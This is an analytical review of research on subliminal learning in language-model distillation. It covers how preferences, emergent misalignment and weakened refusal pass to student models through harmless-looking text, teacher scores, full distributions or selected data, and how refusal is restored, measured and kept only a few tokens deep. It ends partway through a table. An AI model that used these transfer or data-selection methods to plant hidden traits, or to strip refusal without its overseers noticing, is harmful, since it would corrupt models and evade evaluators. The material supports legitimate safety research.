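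Such sensitivity helps explain why results vary so much between groups. Three groups trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct students of a cat-loving teacher at rank 8. Liu and colleagues report an average rate of 6.5%, Nief and colleagues 39.0%, and Blank and colleagues 67.7%. The groups used different learning rates, numbers of passes through the data and values of $\alpha$. Two of them also disagree about optimisers, the rules that turn gradients into weight updates. Blank and colleagues found that plain stochastic gradient descent fails to transmit the preference, even when it fits the training data as well as the Adam optimiser does. Nief and colleagues found that it transmits the preference about as well as Adam. Blank and colleagues could not reproduce that result with the other group's settings.

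It seems reasonable to call the effect a LoRA artefact for animal preferences in the open models tested so far, but that is too strong as a general description. Blank and colleagues also found no subliminal learning of animal preferences with full fine-tuning, in three models. In their experiments, full fine-tuning did transmit stronger steering vectors, but less consistently than LoRA. Madl's main experiments trained all of the student's weights, and a preference for an omitted token transferred. Cloud and colleagues' original results included OpenAI models, and OpenAI doesn't disclose how its fine-tuning service works.

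Nief and colleagues tested how the teacher's temperature affects transfer. For cats, greedy decoding produced the strongest transfer, so tail tokens were not needed, and adding random variation only weakened the signal. For eagles, higher temperatures worked better. Nief and colleagues suggest that the difference depends on how confident the teacher is at the divergence tokens. If the teacher strongly favours one biased digit, greedy decoding selects it every time. If the bias is spread over several digits, greedy decoding selects only one of them, while sampling produces each in proportion to its probability.

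Raising the temperature affects more than the unlikely tokens, so the eagle result does not by itself show that the tail carries the preference. In Nief and colleagues' illustration, a teacher gives 50% to "4" and 50% to "6". Sampling reveals both digits and greedy decoding reveals only one, though neither is in the tail. One could test whether the tail is needed by raising the temperature while restricting the teacher to its few most likely tokens. If eagle preferences still transferred better than with greedy decoding, the benefit would come from likely alternatives.

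### Selecting text instead of writing it

A training set can transmit a trait even if no biased teacher wrote any of it. In *Subliminal Effects in Your Data*, Aden-Ali, Golowich and colleagues (2026) introduced logit-linear selection, which picks examples from an existing dataset. They used preference data, in which each example consists of a prompt $p$, a preferred reply $r^+$ and a rejected reply $r^-$. With $s$ for a system prompt that describes the target trait, the score of an example is

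$$w = \big[\ln P(r^+ \mid s, p) - \ln P(r^+ \mid p)\big] - \big[\ln P(r^- \mid s, p) - \ln P(r^- \mid p)\big].$$

Each bracket is a preference gap in which the only neutral prompt is an empty system prompt. Suppose the trait prompt raises the log-probability of the preferred reply from −40.0 to −39.7 and lowers that of the rejected reply from −35.0 to −35.1. The score is then 0.3 + 0.1 = 0.4. The method keeps the highest-scoring fraction of examples and trains a student model on them.

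In one demonstration, the trait prompt asked for replies in Spanish. The dataset contained no Spanish, but the student trained on the selected examples replied in Spanish. The same procedure worked for animal preferences and an evil ruler persona. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) confirmed that selected data increased the target traits more than a random subset of the same data did.

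Aden-Ali and colleagues explain this with an approximation that three of them had verified empirically in earlier work:

$$\ln P(r \mid s, p) \approx \langle \psi(p,r), \phi(s) \rangle.$$

Here $\psi(p,r)$ is a vector representing the example, $\phi(s)$ is a vector representing the system prompt, and the angle brackets denote their dot product. A reply's gap is approximately the dot product of $\psi(p,r)$ with $\phi(s) - \phi(\emptyset)$, where $\emptyset$ is an empty prompt and the difference is the direction that corresponds to the trait. Most examples have nothing to do with Spanish, but nearly all have a slightly positive or negative dot product with the trait's direction. Selecting thousands of slightly positive examples produces many small pushes toward the trait, which add up.

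Liu and colleagues found a similar build-up in number sequences. A single example's gap barely predicted the effect of one training step on it, with correlations between 0.05 and 0.27. Over 200 steps, the average gap of a group of examples predicted the student's movement much better, with correlations between 0.77 and 0.85. In another experiment, all the numbers came from a teacher prompted to love cats, and the researchers sorted them by how much an owl prompt would have raised their probability. Students trained on the top sixth mentioned owls 15.7% of the time, compared with 0.1% for students trained on the bottom sixth.

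Unlike ordinary subliminal learning, logit-linear selection transfers between model families. Selection alone can't be the reason. For Qwen, Llama and Gemma students, Liu and colleagues selected the quarter of another model's number sequences with the highest gaps, computed with the student itself. After training on these sequences, the students mentioned owls at most 2.1% of the time, compared with 6.8 to 29.3% after training on their own family's numbers. The type of data may matter more. Ordinary replies differ in tone, style and content, which different models probably represent in related ways, whereas links between animals and arbitrary numbers are specific to one network. The training methods also differed, so this comparison can't establish the cause.

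### Whether the tail is the carrier

The five-token model from the previous section shows how entanglement, divergence tokens and steering vectors can all describe the same change. If a trait adds 0.2 to the first number in the hidden state, the probability of token A rises from 55.7% to 57.6%, and that of the unlikely token D falls from 1.7% to 1.2%. This single shift changes A more in absolute terms and D more in relative terms. Greedy text doesn't reveal the shift here, because A remains the most likely token. But at another position, where the first number is −0.1, C is slightly more likely than A, and the same shift puts A first, so that position has a divergence token.

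Madl found this pattern in a real network. A single direction inside the student accounted for 99.5% of the variation in how much training raised each token's logit, and the output matrix determined which tokens rose together. He therefore considers the steering-vector and entanglement accounts two descriptions of one mechanism. A training experiment by Liu and colleagues supports this view. They penalised Qwen students for moving along the trait's direction, measuring that movement by the students' log-probabilities on a fixed set of questions and answers. The penalty reduced the students' preference for owls from 30.7% to 1.7%, with almost no loss of accuracy on the number task.

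Sampling also gives more weight to likely tokens. Liu and colleagues prove that the average preference gap of a biased teacher's own replies equals the KL divergence between its biased and neutral distributions, averaged over the neutral prompts. This divergence weights each token by its probability under the biased prompt. Doubling a token's probability from 0.1% to 0.2% contributes about 0.0014 nats, while doubling another's from 40% to 80% contributes 0.55 nats, 400 times as much. Unlikely tokens can still matter if many of them shift together, as they might when a teacher chooses among hundreds of numbers. They can matter even more in logit-linear selection, because the text doesn't come from the teacher's own distribution. Doubling a token's probability then adds 0.69 to an example's score whenever the token occurs, however unlikely the token was.

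The tail is therefore best understood as one place where a shared internal shift shows, not as the general carrier of subliminal learning. Greedy text is enough to transfer at least some preferences, as in the cat experiment and in Madl's. Unlikely tokens may still carry part of the signal for others, since excluding tokens below 5% halved the transfer of an owl preference, but no one seems to have isolated that part. A clean test would take a biased teacher's sampled text and replace only its tail tokens with those an unprompted teacher would have produced at the same positions. It would also do the reverse, putting the biased teacher's tail tokens into otherwise neutral text. If a student trained on the first text did not acquire the preference and a student trained on the second did, the tail would be the carrier in that case.

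## Misalignment and refusal passed on by samples, scores and full distributions

The kind of training that transmits a fondness for owls can also transmit harmful behaviour. In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026) varied only what the student received from the same harmful teacher: sampled text, full output distributions, or the teacher's probabilities for tokens the student had written.

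### One teacher, three training signals

Askin and colleagues made each teacher by fine-tuning an ordinary chat model on about 4,100 harmful answers of one kind, such as bad medical advice. In one example, a user who feels well on an antidepressant asks about stopping, and the answer encourages them to simply stop taking the pills. Training on such a narrow set tends to make a model give harmful answers on unrelated subjects too, an effect called emergent misalignment.

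Each student started as a copy of the original chat model and trained on replies to 240 ordinary prompts about 29 subjects. When the teacher wrote the replies, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored them from 0 to 100 for alignment and coherence, and the researchers kept only those that scored at least 60 on both. In the final tests, a reply counted as misaligned if it scored below 30 for alignment but above 50 for coherence.

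With $p$ for the teacher's probabilities, $q$ for the student's, and $x_1, \dots, x_N$ for the tokens of a reply, the three losses are

$$L_{\text{text}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{x \sim p} \sum_i \ln q(x_i \mid x_{<i}),$$

$$L_{\text{full}} = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p} \sum_i D\big(p(\cdot \mid x_{<i}) \,\|\, q(\cdot \mid x_{<i})\big),$$

$$L_{\text{scores}} = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim q} \sum_i \big[\ln q(x_i \mid x_{<i}) - \ln p(x_i \mid x_{<i})\big].$$

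The text loss rewards the student for giving a high probability to each token the teacher wrote. The full-distribution loss compares the two models' probabilities over the whole vocabulary at every position of the teacher's text. The score loss is a form of on-policy distillation in which the teacher supplies only one number per token, the log-probability it assigns to the token the student wrote.

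The table shows how often students based on Llama 3.1 8B gave misaligned replies, averaged over four teachers. The original model did so 6.7% of the time and the teachers 83.3%.

| What the student received | Ordinary prompts | Maths problems |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher's text | 57.6% | 25.6% |
| Teacher's scores on the student's text | 67.2% | 24.5% |
| Full distribution on the teacher's text | 71.5% | 31.8% |

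All three signals transmitted most of the misalignment when the prompts were ordinary. Maths problems transmitted much less, even though the students saw about six times as many replies. Askin and colleagues suggest that maths solutions contain fewer divergence tokens.

The small advantage of full distributions over scores does not hold more broadly. Averaged over twelve teachers and twelve kinds of test prompt, Llama students gave misaligned replies 41.2% of the time after training on scores and 39.9% after training on full distributions. The corresponding figures were 38.9% and 39.7% for Qwen3-14B, and 36.5% and 36.0% for OLMo 3 7B. Students trained on text did so only 26 to 30% of the time. More training on text would probably not have closed the gap, because those students had almost stopped changing by the second of three passes through the data.

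### What scores leave out

The full distribution gives the student a probability for every token, including those neither model would ever write. Scores contain very little of this information. Piskorz, Berthon and van der Schaar (2026), in *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?*, derive the gradients for both directions of the KL divergence. For the full-distribution loss, the gradient for token $v$'s logit is $q_v - p_v$. For the divergence that the score loss estimates, it is

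$$q_v\left[\ln \frac{q_v}{p_v} - D(q \,\|\, p)\right].$$

The leading factor $q_v$ makes the gradient small whenever the student gives a token low probability, even if the teacher doesn't. A three-token vocabulary shows the difference. A positive gradient means training lowers the token's logit.

| Token | Student | Teacher | Gradient, full distribution | Gradient, scores (average) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
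| A | 0.6000 | 0.40 | 0.200 | 0.191 |
| B | 0.3999 | 0.59 | −0.190 | −0.190 |
| C | 0.0001 | 0.01 | −0.0099 | −0.0005 |

The two losses have almost the same effect on the likely tokens, but the score loss raises the probability of the unlikely token, C, only about 1/21 as strongly. In practice, this increase would come in rare jumps, because the student would sample C only once in 10,000 draws.

Scores nevertheless transmitted about as much misalignment as full distributions, and this evidently didn't require the teacher's probabilities for tokens the students would almost never write. The teacher's tail could still play a role, because a token that is likely for the student may be unlikely for the teacher. If the student writes "consult your doctor" and the teacher gives "consult" a probability of 1%, the score is very low and training makes the student less likely to write it again. But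 in the top-k experiments by Tang and colleagues, a preference for an animal transferred best with the teacher's 5 to 30 most likely tokens. Together, these results are good evidence that a student can acquire a trait without access to the teacher's full tail.

Apart from the filter, training on text and training on full distributions have the same objective in expectation, but full distributions give a less noisy estimate of it. With only about 1,200 replies to learn from, less noise could explain much of the advantage of full distributions over text, so that advantage isn't evidence that the tail matters either.

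The extra signal can also be directly related to the trait. In Tang and colleagues' on-policy experiments, the students continued ordinary web text, and the researchers screened out any passage that mentioned the target animal. The teacher still placed words related to that animal among its ten most likely tokens over a hundred times as often as the original model did. Removing 43 animal-name tokens from the loss sharply reduced the transfer of a preference for bears but didn't eliminate it. Much of the signal was therefore in the probabilities of high-ranking words that never appeared in the text.

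### Harmless text and a harmful teacher

Askin and colleagues found that a teacher's scores on acceptable replies were enough to make a student misaligned. They were testing whether the score loss merely amplifies harmful replies that the student already writes occasionally. During training, they had Gemini judge each of the student's replies and discarded the misaligned or incoherent ones before they could affect the student. This removed 15 to 20% of the replies but made almost no difference. Llama students gave misaligned replies 39.6% of the time with the filter and 39.3% without it, and for Qwen and OLMo the two rates were also within a percentage point of each other.

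In another test, students learned from the teacher's full distribution on 2,000 maths problems, but the solutions were the dataset's reference answers, not the teacher's own. Their misalignment rate still rose from 6.7% to 21.8%, compared with 28.0% when the teacher wrote the solutions.

In another test, one misaligned model wrote the replies and a different one supplied the distributions. The table shows how often Qwen3-14B students gave misaligned replies to four kinds of prompt. Each model is named after the kind of harmful answer it was trained on.

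| Source of distributions | Writer of the replies | Medical tutoring | Sports summaries | Medical advice | Finance tutoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical tutoring | Medical tutoring | 65.2% | 25.8% | 74.8% | 45.2% |
| Medical tutoring | Sports summaries | 61.5% | 26.5% | 76.0% | 42.8% |
| Sports summaries | Medical tutoring | 5.0% | 19.5% | 20.8% | 5.8% |
| Sports summaries | Sports summaries | 8.5% | 24.5% | 22.2% | 10.5% |

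The pattern of misbehaviour changed greatly with the teacher, the model that supplied the distributions, but hardly at all with the model that wrote the text. Askin and colleagues conclude that the teacher determines which misbehaviour transfers and the text determines how much of it does. Ordinary subliminal-learning experiments can't separate these effects, because the same model writes the text and provides the training signal.

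On-policy distillation doesn't pass on all of a teacher's traits. Piskorz and colleagues found that students picked up less of the teacher's incidental style when they wrote the training text themselves and used the same direction of KL divergence as the score loss. In *SafeSteer* (2026), which uses on-policy distillation to make models safer, the teacher refused nearly all of 805 harmless instructions, but its students did not learn to over-refuse. This may be because a student that almost never refuses harmless requests gives the teacher few refusals to reward. Misalignment may transfer more easily because a student can approach it through many small changes to replies it already writes.

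Askin and colleagues trained all their students with LoRA, and some groups have found that animal preferences transfer only with LoRA. Tang and colleagues transferred one with full fine-tuning, using plain stochastic gradient descent, but in a model with only 160 million parameters. It is still uncertain how strongly misalignment would transfer between larger models under full fine-tuning.

### Refusal lost on harmless text

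A student model can lose some of its ability to refuse even when nothing is wrong with the teacher. In *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment*, Budathoki, Dhakal and colleagues (2026) distilled larger chat models into smaller ones on harmless instructions. They varied whether each model received the text as plain text or in its usual chat template, which marks the user's and the assistant's turns. The table shows how often the students complied with harmful requests from two standard test sets. These requests were always given in the chat template.

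| Student's template in training | Teacher's template | Llama 3.2 3B, HarmBench | Gemma 2 2B, SORRY-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| No distillation | – | 12.2% | 16.0% |
| Plain | Plain | 29.8% | 19.2% |
| Plain | Chat | 11.4% | 16.9% |
| Chat | Plain | 13.4% | 18.3% |
| Chat | Chat | 39.8% | 51.4% |

Budathoki and colleagues conclude that the student's template is the main cause of the drop in refusals. Their results seem to fit a joint effect of the teacher's and student's templates better, since refusals fell sharply only when both models used the same one. Ordinary fine-tuning on the dataset's own answers, without a teacher, also raised Gemma's compliance, to 53.2%. A student that refuses less after distillation may therefore not have inherited this from its teacher.

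Training on a safer teacher's responses doesn't reliably keep a student safe. *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* (2026) used replies from OpenAI's o1-mini to teach students to resist jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's refusals. Only 3.1% of jailbreaks worked on the teacher, but the students became less safe. *Black-Box Behavioral Distillation Breaks Safety Alignment in Medical LLMs* (Jahan and Sun, 2025) also found a loss of safety after training a student on harmless medical answers, but the student and teacher had different base models, which makes the cause hard to identify.

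To measure what a student inherits, one needs a control student with an unmodified teacher. König, Kazmi and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation*, included one. They weakened the teacher's refusal by subtracting a steering vector from its activations, at several strengths, and had it answer 1,000 harmless prompts. Students of the same base model trained on these answers, and the researchers then sent them 100 harmful requests. The transfer ratio compares the student's change with the teacher's:

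$$\tau = \frac{\text{student's compliance} - \text{control student's compliance}}{\text{steered teacher's compliance} - \text{unsteered teacher's compliance}}.$$

| Steering strength | Llama 2 7B teacher | Qwen2.5-7B teacher | Llama student | Qwen student | Llama $\tau$ | Qwen $\tau$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (control) | 1% | 4% | 2% | 6% | – | – |
| 0.10 | 14% | 23% | 1% | 12% | −0.08 | 0.32 |
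| 0.15 | 45% | 59% | 5% | 25% | 0.07 | 0.35 |
| 0.20 | 94% | 83% | 25% | 41% | 0.25 | 0.44 |
| 0.25 | 97% | 92% | 33% | 60% | 0.32 | 0.61 |

The Qwen students' compliance rose steadily with their teacher's, but the Llama students' compliance hardly changed until the teacher complied with nearly every request. König and colleagues attribute this delay to stronger alignment in Llama 2. However, the delay is in the number of harmful replies, and the Llama students' probability of refusing may have been falling before that number rose.

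The teachers generated their answers by greedy decoding, so a student can inherit weakened refusal from text that contains only the teacher's most likely token at each step. König and colleagues didn't test a random steering vector of the same size, so some of the effect may come from steering the teacher in any direction rather than from weakening its refusal. At the highest steering strength, 19% of the Llama teacher's outputs in the safety test were degenerate.

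A model can even stop refusing harmful requests by learning from itself. In *Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation*, Abdel Sadek, Di Gennaro and Yang (2026) used the same model as teacher and student, but gave the teacher an extra cue, such as "Excellent" or "I like Owls". After each update, the student became the next teacher. The training prompts were 20 harmful requests that the model initially refused or answered safely. The cues alone did not make the original model more compliant.

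With "Excellent" as the cue, training on the full distribution over the teacher's text raised compliance on SORRY-Bench from 26% to 94% for Phi-4 14B and from 31% to 97% for Qwen3 14B. When the student wrote the text, compliance reached 47 to 57%. The cue "Do not help with my request" caused no comparable increase.

These figures come from the checkpoint with the worst safety scores in each run. The model also wrote new replies in each round, so once it began to comply, its unsafe replies could reinforce the change in later rounds. That can't explain how the decline began, and Abdel Sadek and colleagues don't identify the mechanism. Random harmless prompts did not cause the decline. But when the researchers used gradients to select harmless prompts that would push the model towards unsafe replies, on-policy training raised compliance to 70% for Phi-4 and 53% for Qwen3. As with the selected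 data that made a student reply in Spanish, the effect depended on which harmless examples they chose.

### Refusal restored by an aligned teacher

Distillation can also repair a model, and it does so more completely than it corrupts one. Askin and colleagues took Llama students that gave misaligned replies 75.3% of the time and trained them on the full distributions of the original aligned model. On ordinary prompts, this reduced the rate to 0.4%. The rate fell to 3.3% even when the training text consisted of the harmful replies that had corrupted the students. This worked because the loss trains the students to match the teacher's distribution, which at each position favoured a safer continuation than the harmful one in the text. Askin and colleagues suggest that repair is easier because these models had extensive safety training before their brief harmful training.

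A repair doesn't need the teacher's detailed tail. Guo, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Distillation for LLM Safety*, match only the teacher's $K$ most likely tokens and treat all the others as a single token, like one of the repairs that Anshumann and colleagues tested:

$$\ell = \sum_{v \in \text{top } K} p_v \ln \frac{p_v}{q_v} + m_t \ln \frac{m_t}{m_s},$$

where $m_t$ and $m_s$ are again the teacher's and the student's tail mass. In the earlier twelve-token example, where the renormalised top-k loss was zero, this loss would be 0.335 nats, the same as the full divergence.

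Guo and colleagues started with models that an attacker had fine-tuned to write database queries, a useful skill, and on 1,500 harmful examples. To repair the models, they trained a student that learned from the original model on harmful prompts and from the attacked model on database tasks, so that it would keep the skill. The table shows results when the attack, the repair and the test all used a plain template.

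| Model | Harmful replies: original | After the attack | After the repair | Correct queries: attacked | Repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 18.6% | 61.9% | 20.1% | 60.3% | 60.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 29.6% | 61.0% | 26.0% | 68.3% | 69.1% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 6.7% | 62.1% | 9.4% | 68.3% | 68.2% |

Refusal returned to roughly its original level, with almost no change in the skill. The method worked less well when the attacker and the defender used different templates. Refusal can evidently recover without detailed probabilities for unlikely tokens, but those might still help, because Guo and colleagues compared the method with four other repair methods and not with a full-vocabulary version of the same loss.

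### A disposition that crosses model families

In most of these experiments, the student started from the same model as its teacher. *Imprinting* tests whether correct answers to ordinary questions can pass a disposition to students with other base models. The harm-accepting and harm-avoiding teachers, both made from Qwen3-32B, were trained on the same 22 short scenarios with opposite endings. They then answered science and reasoning questions, and the researchers kept only the questions that every teacher had answered correctly. The resulting training data contained no harmful requests or refusals.

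The test was a set of business decisions in which an AI system can either pursue its goal or avoid a risk of harm to people. In one, faster routes would halve delivery times but carry a 5% chance of minor injuries to pedestrians. The harm-accepting teacher avoided harm in 24.9% of cases and the harm-avoiding teacher in 56.3%. The table shows how often their students avoided harm.

| Student | Before distillation | Harm-accepting teacher | Unmodified teacher | Harm-avoiding teacher |
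|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 35.3% | 31.0% | 45.6% | 58.7% |
| Ministral 8B | 14.0% | 18.9% | 25.1% | 34.2% |
| Granite 4.1 8B | 24.1% | 28.1% | 44.7% | 51.5% |

In every row, the students rank in the same order as their teachers. Training on correct answers from the unmodified teacher also made students more cautious, so two of the three students of the harm-accepting teacher ended up slightly more cautious than they began. Comparing a student only with itself before training would therefore have hidden the teacher's influence. The effect was weaker when the teachers came from another model, Mistral Small 3.2, and the Granite students of the two teachers hardly differed. Students of the two teachers showed no consistent difference in refusing harmful requests, so an evaluator who tested only refusal could miss the disposition.

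Much of the signal was in the divergence tokens, which made up about 2% of the text. Excluding them from the loss reduced the gap between the two Qwen students from 27.7 to 19.6 percentage points, and between the Granite students from 23.5 to 9.5. Excluding the same number of random positions did not reduce it consistently. The remaining gap could come from smaller probability shifts that don't change the top choice, but the experiment doesn't show whether those shifts involve likely or unlikely tokens.

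Paraphrasing did not remove the disposition either. Each of the three original student models rewrote the teachers' answers, and in all nine combinations of rewriter and student, the harm-avoiding teacher still produced the more cautious student. When Qwen2.5-7B did the rewriting, about two thirds of the words that had been divergence tokens still were. The signal therefore probably does not depend entirely on the exact tokens one model sampled.

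Scores alone also transmitted the disposition across model families, but less strongly than text. When the students wrote their own answers and the teachers only scored them, the gap was 7.4 points for Qwen and 9.1 for Granite, compared with averages of about 23 and 20 for text over three training runs. Askin and colleagues found the opposite order. The two studies differ in how teacher and student are related, and *Imprinting* used a learning rate ten times lower for scores than for text, so neither result establishes which signal is generally stronger. *Imprinting* also trained all its students with LoRA.

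The difference also persisted after safety training with preference optimisation, which trains a model to favour better replies over worse ones. This training made the students more cautious, but the Qwen student of the harm-accepting teacher still avoided harm in 39.3% of cases, compared with 52.1% for the student of the unmodified teacher. For the Granite students, the figures were 65.5% and 72.5%.

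## Where refusal sits in the distribution

Most experiments on transferred refusal count refusals in finished replies, which can hide a change until it is large. This may have happened with König and colleagues' Llama students. A model's probabilities are a finer measure. Because refusals tend to begin with the same few words, the probability of those words before the model has written anything gives an estimate of how likely it is to refuse.

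### Scoring a refusal before the model writes it

For each family of models, *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) defines a set $R$ of the tokens most likely to begin a refusal. It adds up their probabilities at the first position of the reply and takes the log-odds of the total:

$$P_{\text{refusal}} = \sum_{v \in R} p_v, \qquad \text{score} = \ln \frac{P_{\text{refusal}}}{1 - P_{\text{refusal}}}.$$

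Log-odds spread out probabilities close to 1. A refusal probability of 0.9 has log-odds of 2.2, while 0.98 has 3.9 and 0.9999 has 9.2. For Gemma 2B, a single refusal token was enough to separate harmful from harmless instructions.

*SDialog* (2025), which describes a toolkit for building and studying chatbots, shows why such a small set of tokens can work. Llama 3 8B Instruct begins most of its refusals with "I". On harmless requests, its first-token probabilities are much more spread out, and the most likely first token, "Here", has an average probability of only 0.26.

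"I" can also begin a helpful answer, so some researchers score longer phrases. Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Discern Truth from Falsehood*, add up the probabilities of a list of openings such as "I cannot" and "I apologize". Short phrases tend to contribute more to this sum. If every token has a probability of 0.5, a two-token phrase has a probability of 25% and a six-token phrase 1.6%. The sum also counts some replies twice if the list includes both a phrase and a longer one that starts with it. *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) corrects for length by dividing each phrase's log-probability by its number of tokens and keeping the highest result. The two-token and six-token phrases would then both score −0.69. This allows comparison between languages that need different numbers of tokens to refuse, but the score is no longer a probability.

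The opening words of a refusal don't establish why a model declines. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) reports that the internal signal preceding a refusal in Qwen3-1.7B mostly promotes forms of the word "as", but those refusals concern questions the model can't answer, not harmful requests. The paper calls an opener "a propensity, not a guarantee". *Refusal Tokens* (2024) proposes a more direct measure, in which developers train a model to start each reply with a special token that marks it as a refusal or an answer. They can then use the probability of the refusal token as a score and adjust the threshold, although the text that follows can still contradict the token.

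### What "I can't" misses

Habibi, Lee and Seif El-Nasr (2026), in *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution*, checked one such score, the log-probability of "I can't" at the start of the reply, against written refusals. They collected full replies from Llama 3.2 3B Instruct to 11,000 prompts, half of them harmful, and had a language model label each reply, with human checks. Llama refused 32% of the prompts. "I can't" accounted for about 88% of refusals, yet the score's AUROC was only 0.764.

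AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen refused prompt scores higher than a randomly chosen answered one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Here, the answered prompt scored higher in almost a quarter of pairs. The 12% of refusals that the phrase doesn't cover can't fully explain this. Even if all of them scored below every answered prompt and all the other refusals scored above, the AUROC would be 0.88, so some refusals that the phrase does cover must have scored below answered prompts. One possible reason is that the labels count as refusals any replies that redirect the user or answer selectively, and these are less clear-cut than a flat "I can't".

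Refusals can be predicted much more accurately from a model's activations before it writes the first word. Howard and colleagues trained a simple classifier on activations at the last token of the prompt, and it predicted whether the greedy reply would be a refusal with an AUROC of 0.992 to 0.996 on seven models. The comparison with phrase probability is loose, because the models and prompts differ and their classifier learned from 1,000 labelled replies. Still, it suggests that the probability of one phrase is a poor summary of what the network has already computed.

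The phrase can also become more probable simply because a model has learned it. Habibi and colleagues fine-tuned their model on 200 examples, half of which were refusals that all began "I can't provide this." They compared the average probability of "I can't" on 5,000 prompts with judged replies to 200 of those prompts. The table's rows for harmless prompts are calculated from the precision and recall they report.

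| Measure | Before fine-tuning | After |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful prompts, probability of "I can't" | 63.1% | 98.3% |
| Harmful prompts, judged refusals | 74% | 97% |
| Harmless prompts, probability of "I can't" | 0.6% | 30% |
| Harmless prompts, judged refusals | 4% | 38% |

On harmful prompts, the probability score rose by 35 points and actual refusals rose by 23. The score showed the correct direction of change but understated refusal before training, when the model had more ways of refusing.

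### From the tail to the head

A model that has only been pretrained rarely refuses. Safety training makes refusal the likely reply, and several studies have looked at where in the text this change occurs.

In *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, Lin et al. (2023) compared three chat models with their base models. They took the chat model's greedy replies to 1,000 prompts and looked up how the base model ranked each token in the same context. The base model ranked 77.7% of the tokens first and 92.2% in its top three. The remaining 5 to 8%, depending on the models, were mostly stylistic, but they also included words of refusal and caution such as "sorry", "cannot" and "However". At those positions, training had moved a token from the tail of the base model's distribution to the top.

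The differences between the base and chat models shrank later in the reply, partly because the base model was given text the chat model had written. Their agreement there shows that the base model could continue such a reply, but not that it would have started one. Counting the positions where the models differ also gives every token equal weight, even though a single "cannot" can determine the rest of a reply.

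Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, studied refusal using 330 harmful instructions. Llama 2 7B Chat began 96.1% of its replies with "I cannot" or "I apologize", and a Gemma 7B chat model began 96.7% with "I am unable". The researchers then had the base models, which had no safety training, continue from the first words of a refusal. The table shows how often the resulting replies were harmful.

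| Base model | No set opening | "I apologize" | "I am unable" | "I apologize, but I cannot" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 68.6% | 14.4% | 8.1% | 2.1% |
| Gemma 7B | 85.4% | 14.1% | 3.9% | 1.0% |

The base models could already complete a refusal once it was started, so safety training could succeed by teaching them only to start one. Qi and colleagues found signs of this when they measured the KL divergence between chat and base models at each position of prewritten harmful answers. The divergence was much larger at the first few tokens than later, a pattern they call shallow safety alignment. Any technique that stops a model from opening with a refusal can therefore undo much of its safety training.

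"Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep" argues that safety training mainly changes the first few tokens of a reply, and traces this to the training data. People who write example refusals don't write replies that begin to comply and then stop. In reinforcement learning, a model that always opens with a refusal almost never samples another opening, so it is rarely penalised for what would come next. Safety training therefore has the least effect on the text that follows an unlikely opening.

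*When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (Lyu, Cai and colleagues, 2026) adds an explanation based on gradients. When a model trains on a written refusal, the gradient for the correct token's logit is $q - 1$, where $q$ is the probability the model gives that token. If the base model gives the first word of a refusal a probability of 0.05 and a later word 0.95, the gradient is 19 times as large for the first word.

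In two Llama base models, the probability of the next token rose sharply after the first few words of a refusal. But it levelled off at around 0.5, where the gradient is still about half as strong as at the first word in the example. Lyu and colleagues point out that the same thing can be worded in many ways, which lowers the probability of any one wording. Much of the later gradient may therefore affect how the model phrases a refusal more than whether it refuses. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) gives a different reason for the concentration in early tokens, which is that they influence every later prediction, so the weights behind them receive gradients from many positions.

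### Training that reaches further

Shallow alignment results from particular training methods, and other methods can affect later tokens in a reply. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) compares a common form of preference optimisation with a version that presents the examples in stages. It measures how much each method suppresses the tokens of 200 unsafe replies. Averaged over three models, suppression between the 20th and 100th tokens was 3.3 with the standard method and 9.0 with the staged one. So even the standard method had some effect well past the opening.

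*ShallowDefend* (2026) instead moves the decision about whether to refuse, by training a model to write an assessment of the request before it replies. The divergence between the safety-trained model and its unaligned counterpart was spread over the assessment, peaked near the token that states the decision, and then faded. A score based on the first token would miss this decision. The same problem probably affects models that reason at length before answering. Howard and colleagues switched off reasoning in the models that had it.

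A model can still recognise harm when the change in its output distribution is shallow. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) inserted the marker that normally opens an assistant's reply at various points in a response and examined the network's activations there. These activations separated harmful from harmless text more clearly the deeper into the response the marker was placed. Activations at the response's own tokens were much less informative. The model's assessment of harm was still present, but it had little influence on which token came next.

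### What temperature brings out

If the alternative to a refusal has low probability, sampling will occasionally produce it. *The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2025) tested four open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters on 876 harmful prompts. Each model answered every prompt 20 times, five times at each of four temperatures from 0 to 1. Another model labelled the replies as refusals, partial answers or compliance. Depending on the model, the replies to 18 to 28% of prompts did not all receive the same label.

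Some of the label changes were not caused by sampling. At temperature 0, where the text should hardly vary, 5 to 12% of prompts still changed label because of rounding differences in the hardware and inconsistent judging. At temperature 1, 13 to 24% did. A switch between a refusal and a partial answer also counts as a change, so these figures overstate how often models went from refusing to complying.

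The instability was concentrated in certain kinds of request. In Llama 3.1 8B, 89% of the copyright requests were unstable (fewer than 16 of the 20 replies had the same label), but none of the self-harm requests were. A single reply matched the verdict from all 20 in 92.5% of cases, largely because most prompts were far from the borderline.

Howard and colleagues measured this most directly. They took the prompts that each of seven models refused under greedy decoding, then sampled ten replies to each at higher temperatures, using truncation to keep the text coherent. At temperature 2, the samples preserved 91.9% of the refusals, but the table uses a stricter measure, the share of these prompts for which at least one of the ten samples was a coherent non-refusal. The last column shows this share with their proposed defence, refusal-gated decoding.

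| Model | Temperature 1 | Temperature 2 | Temperature 2, with gate |
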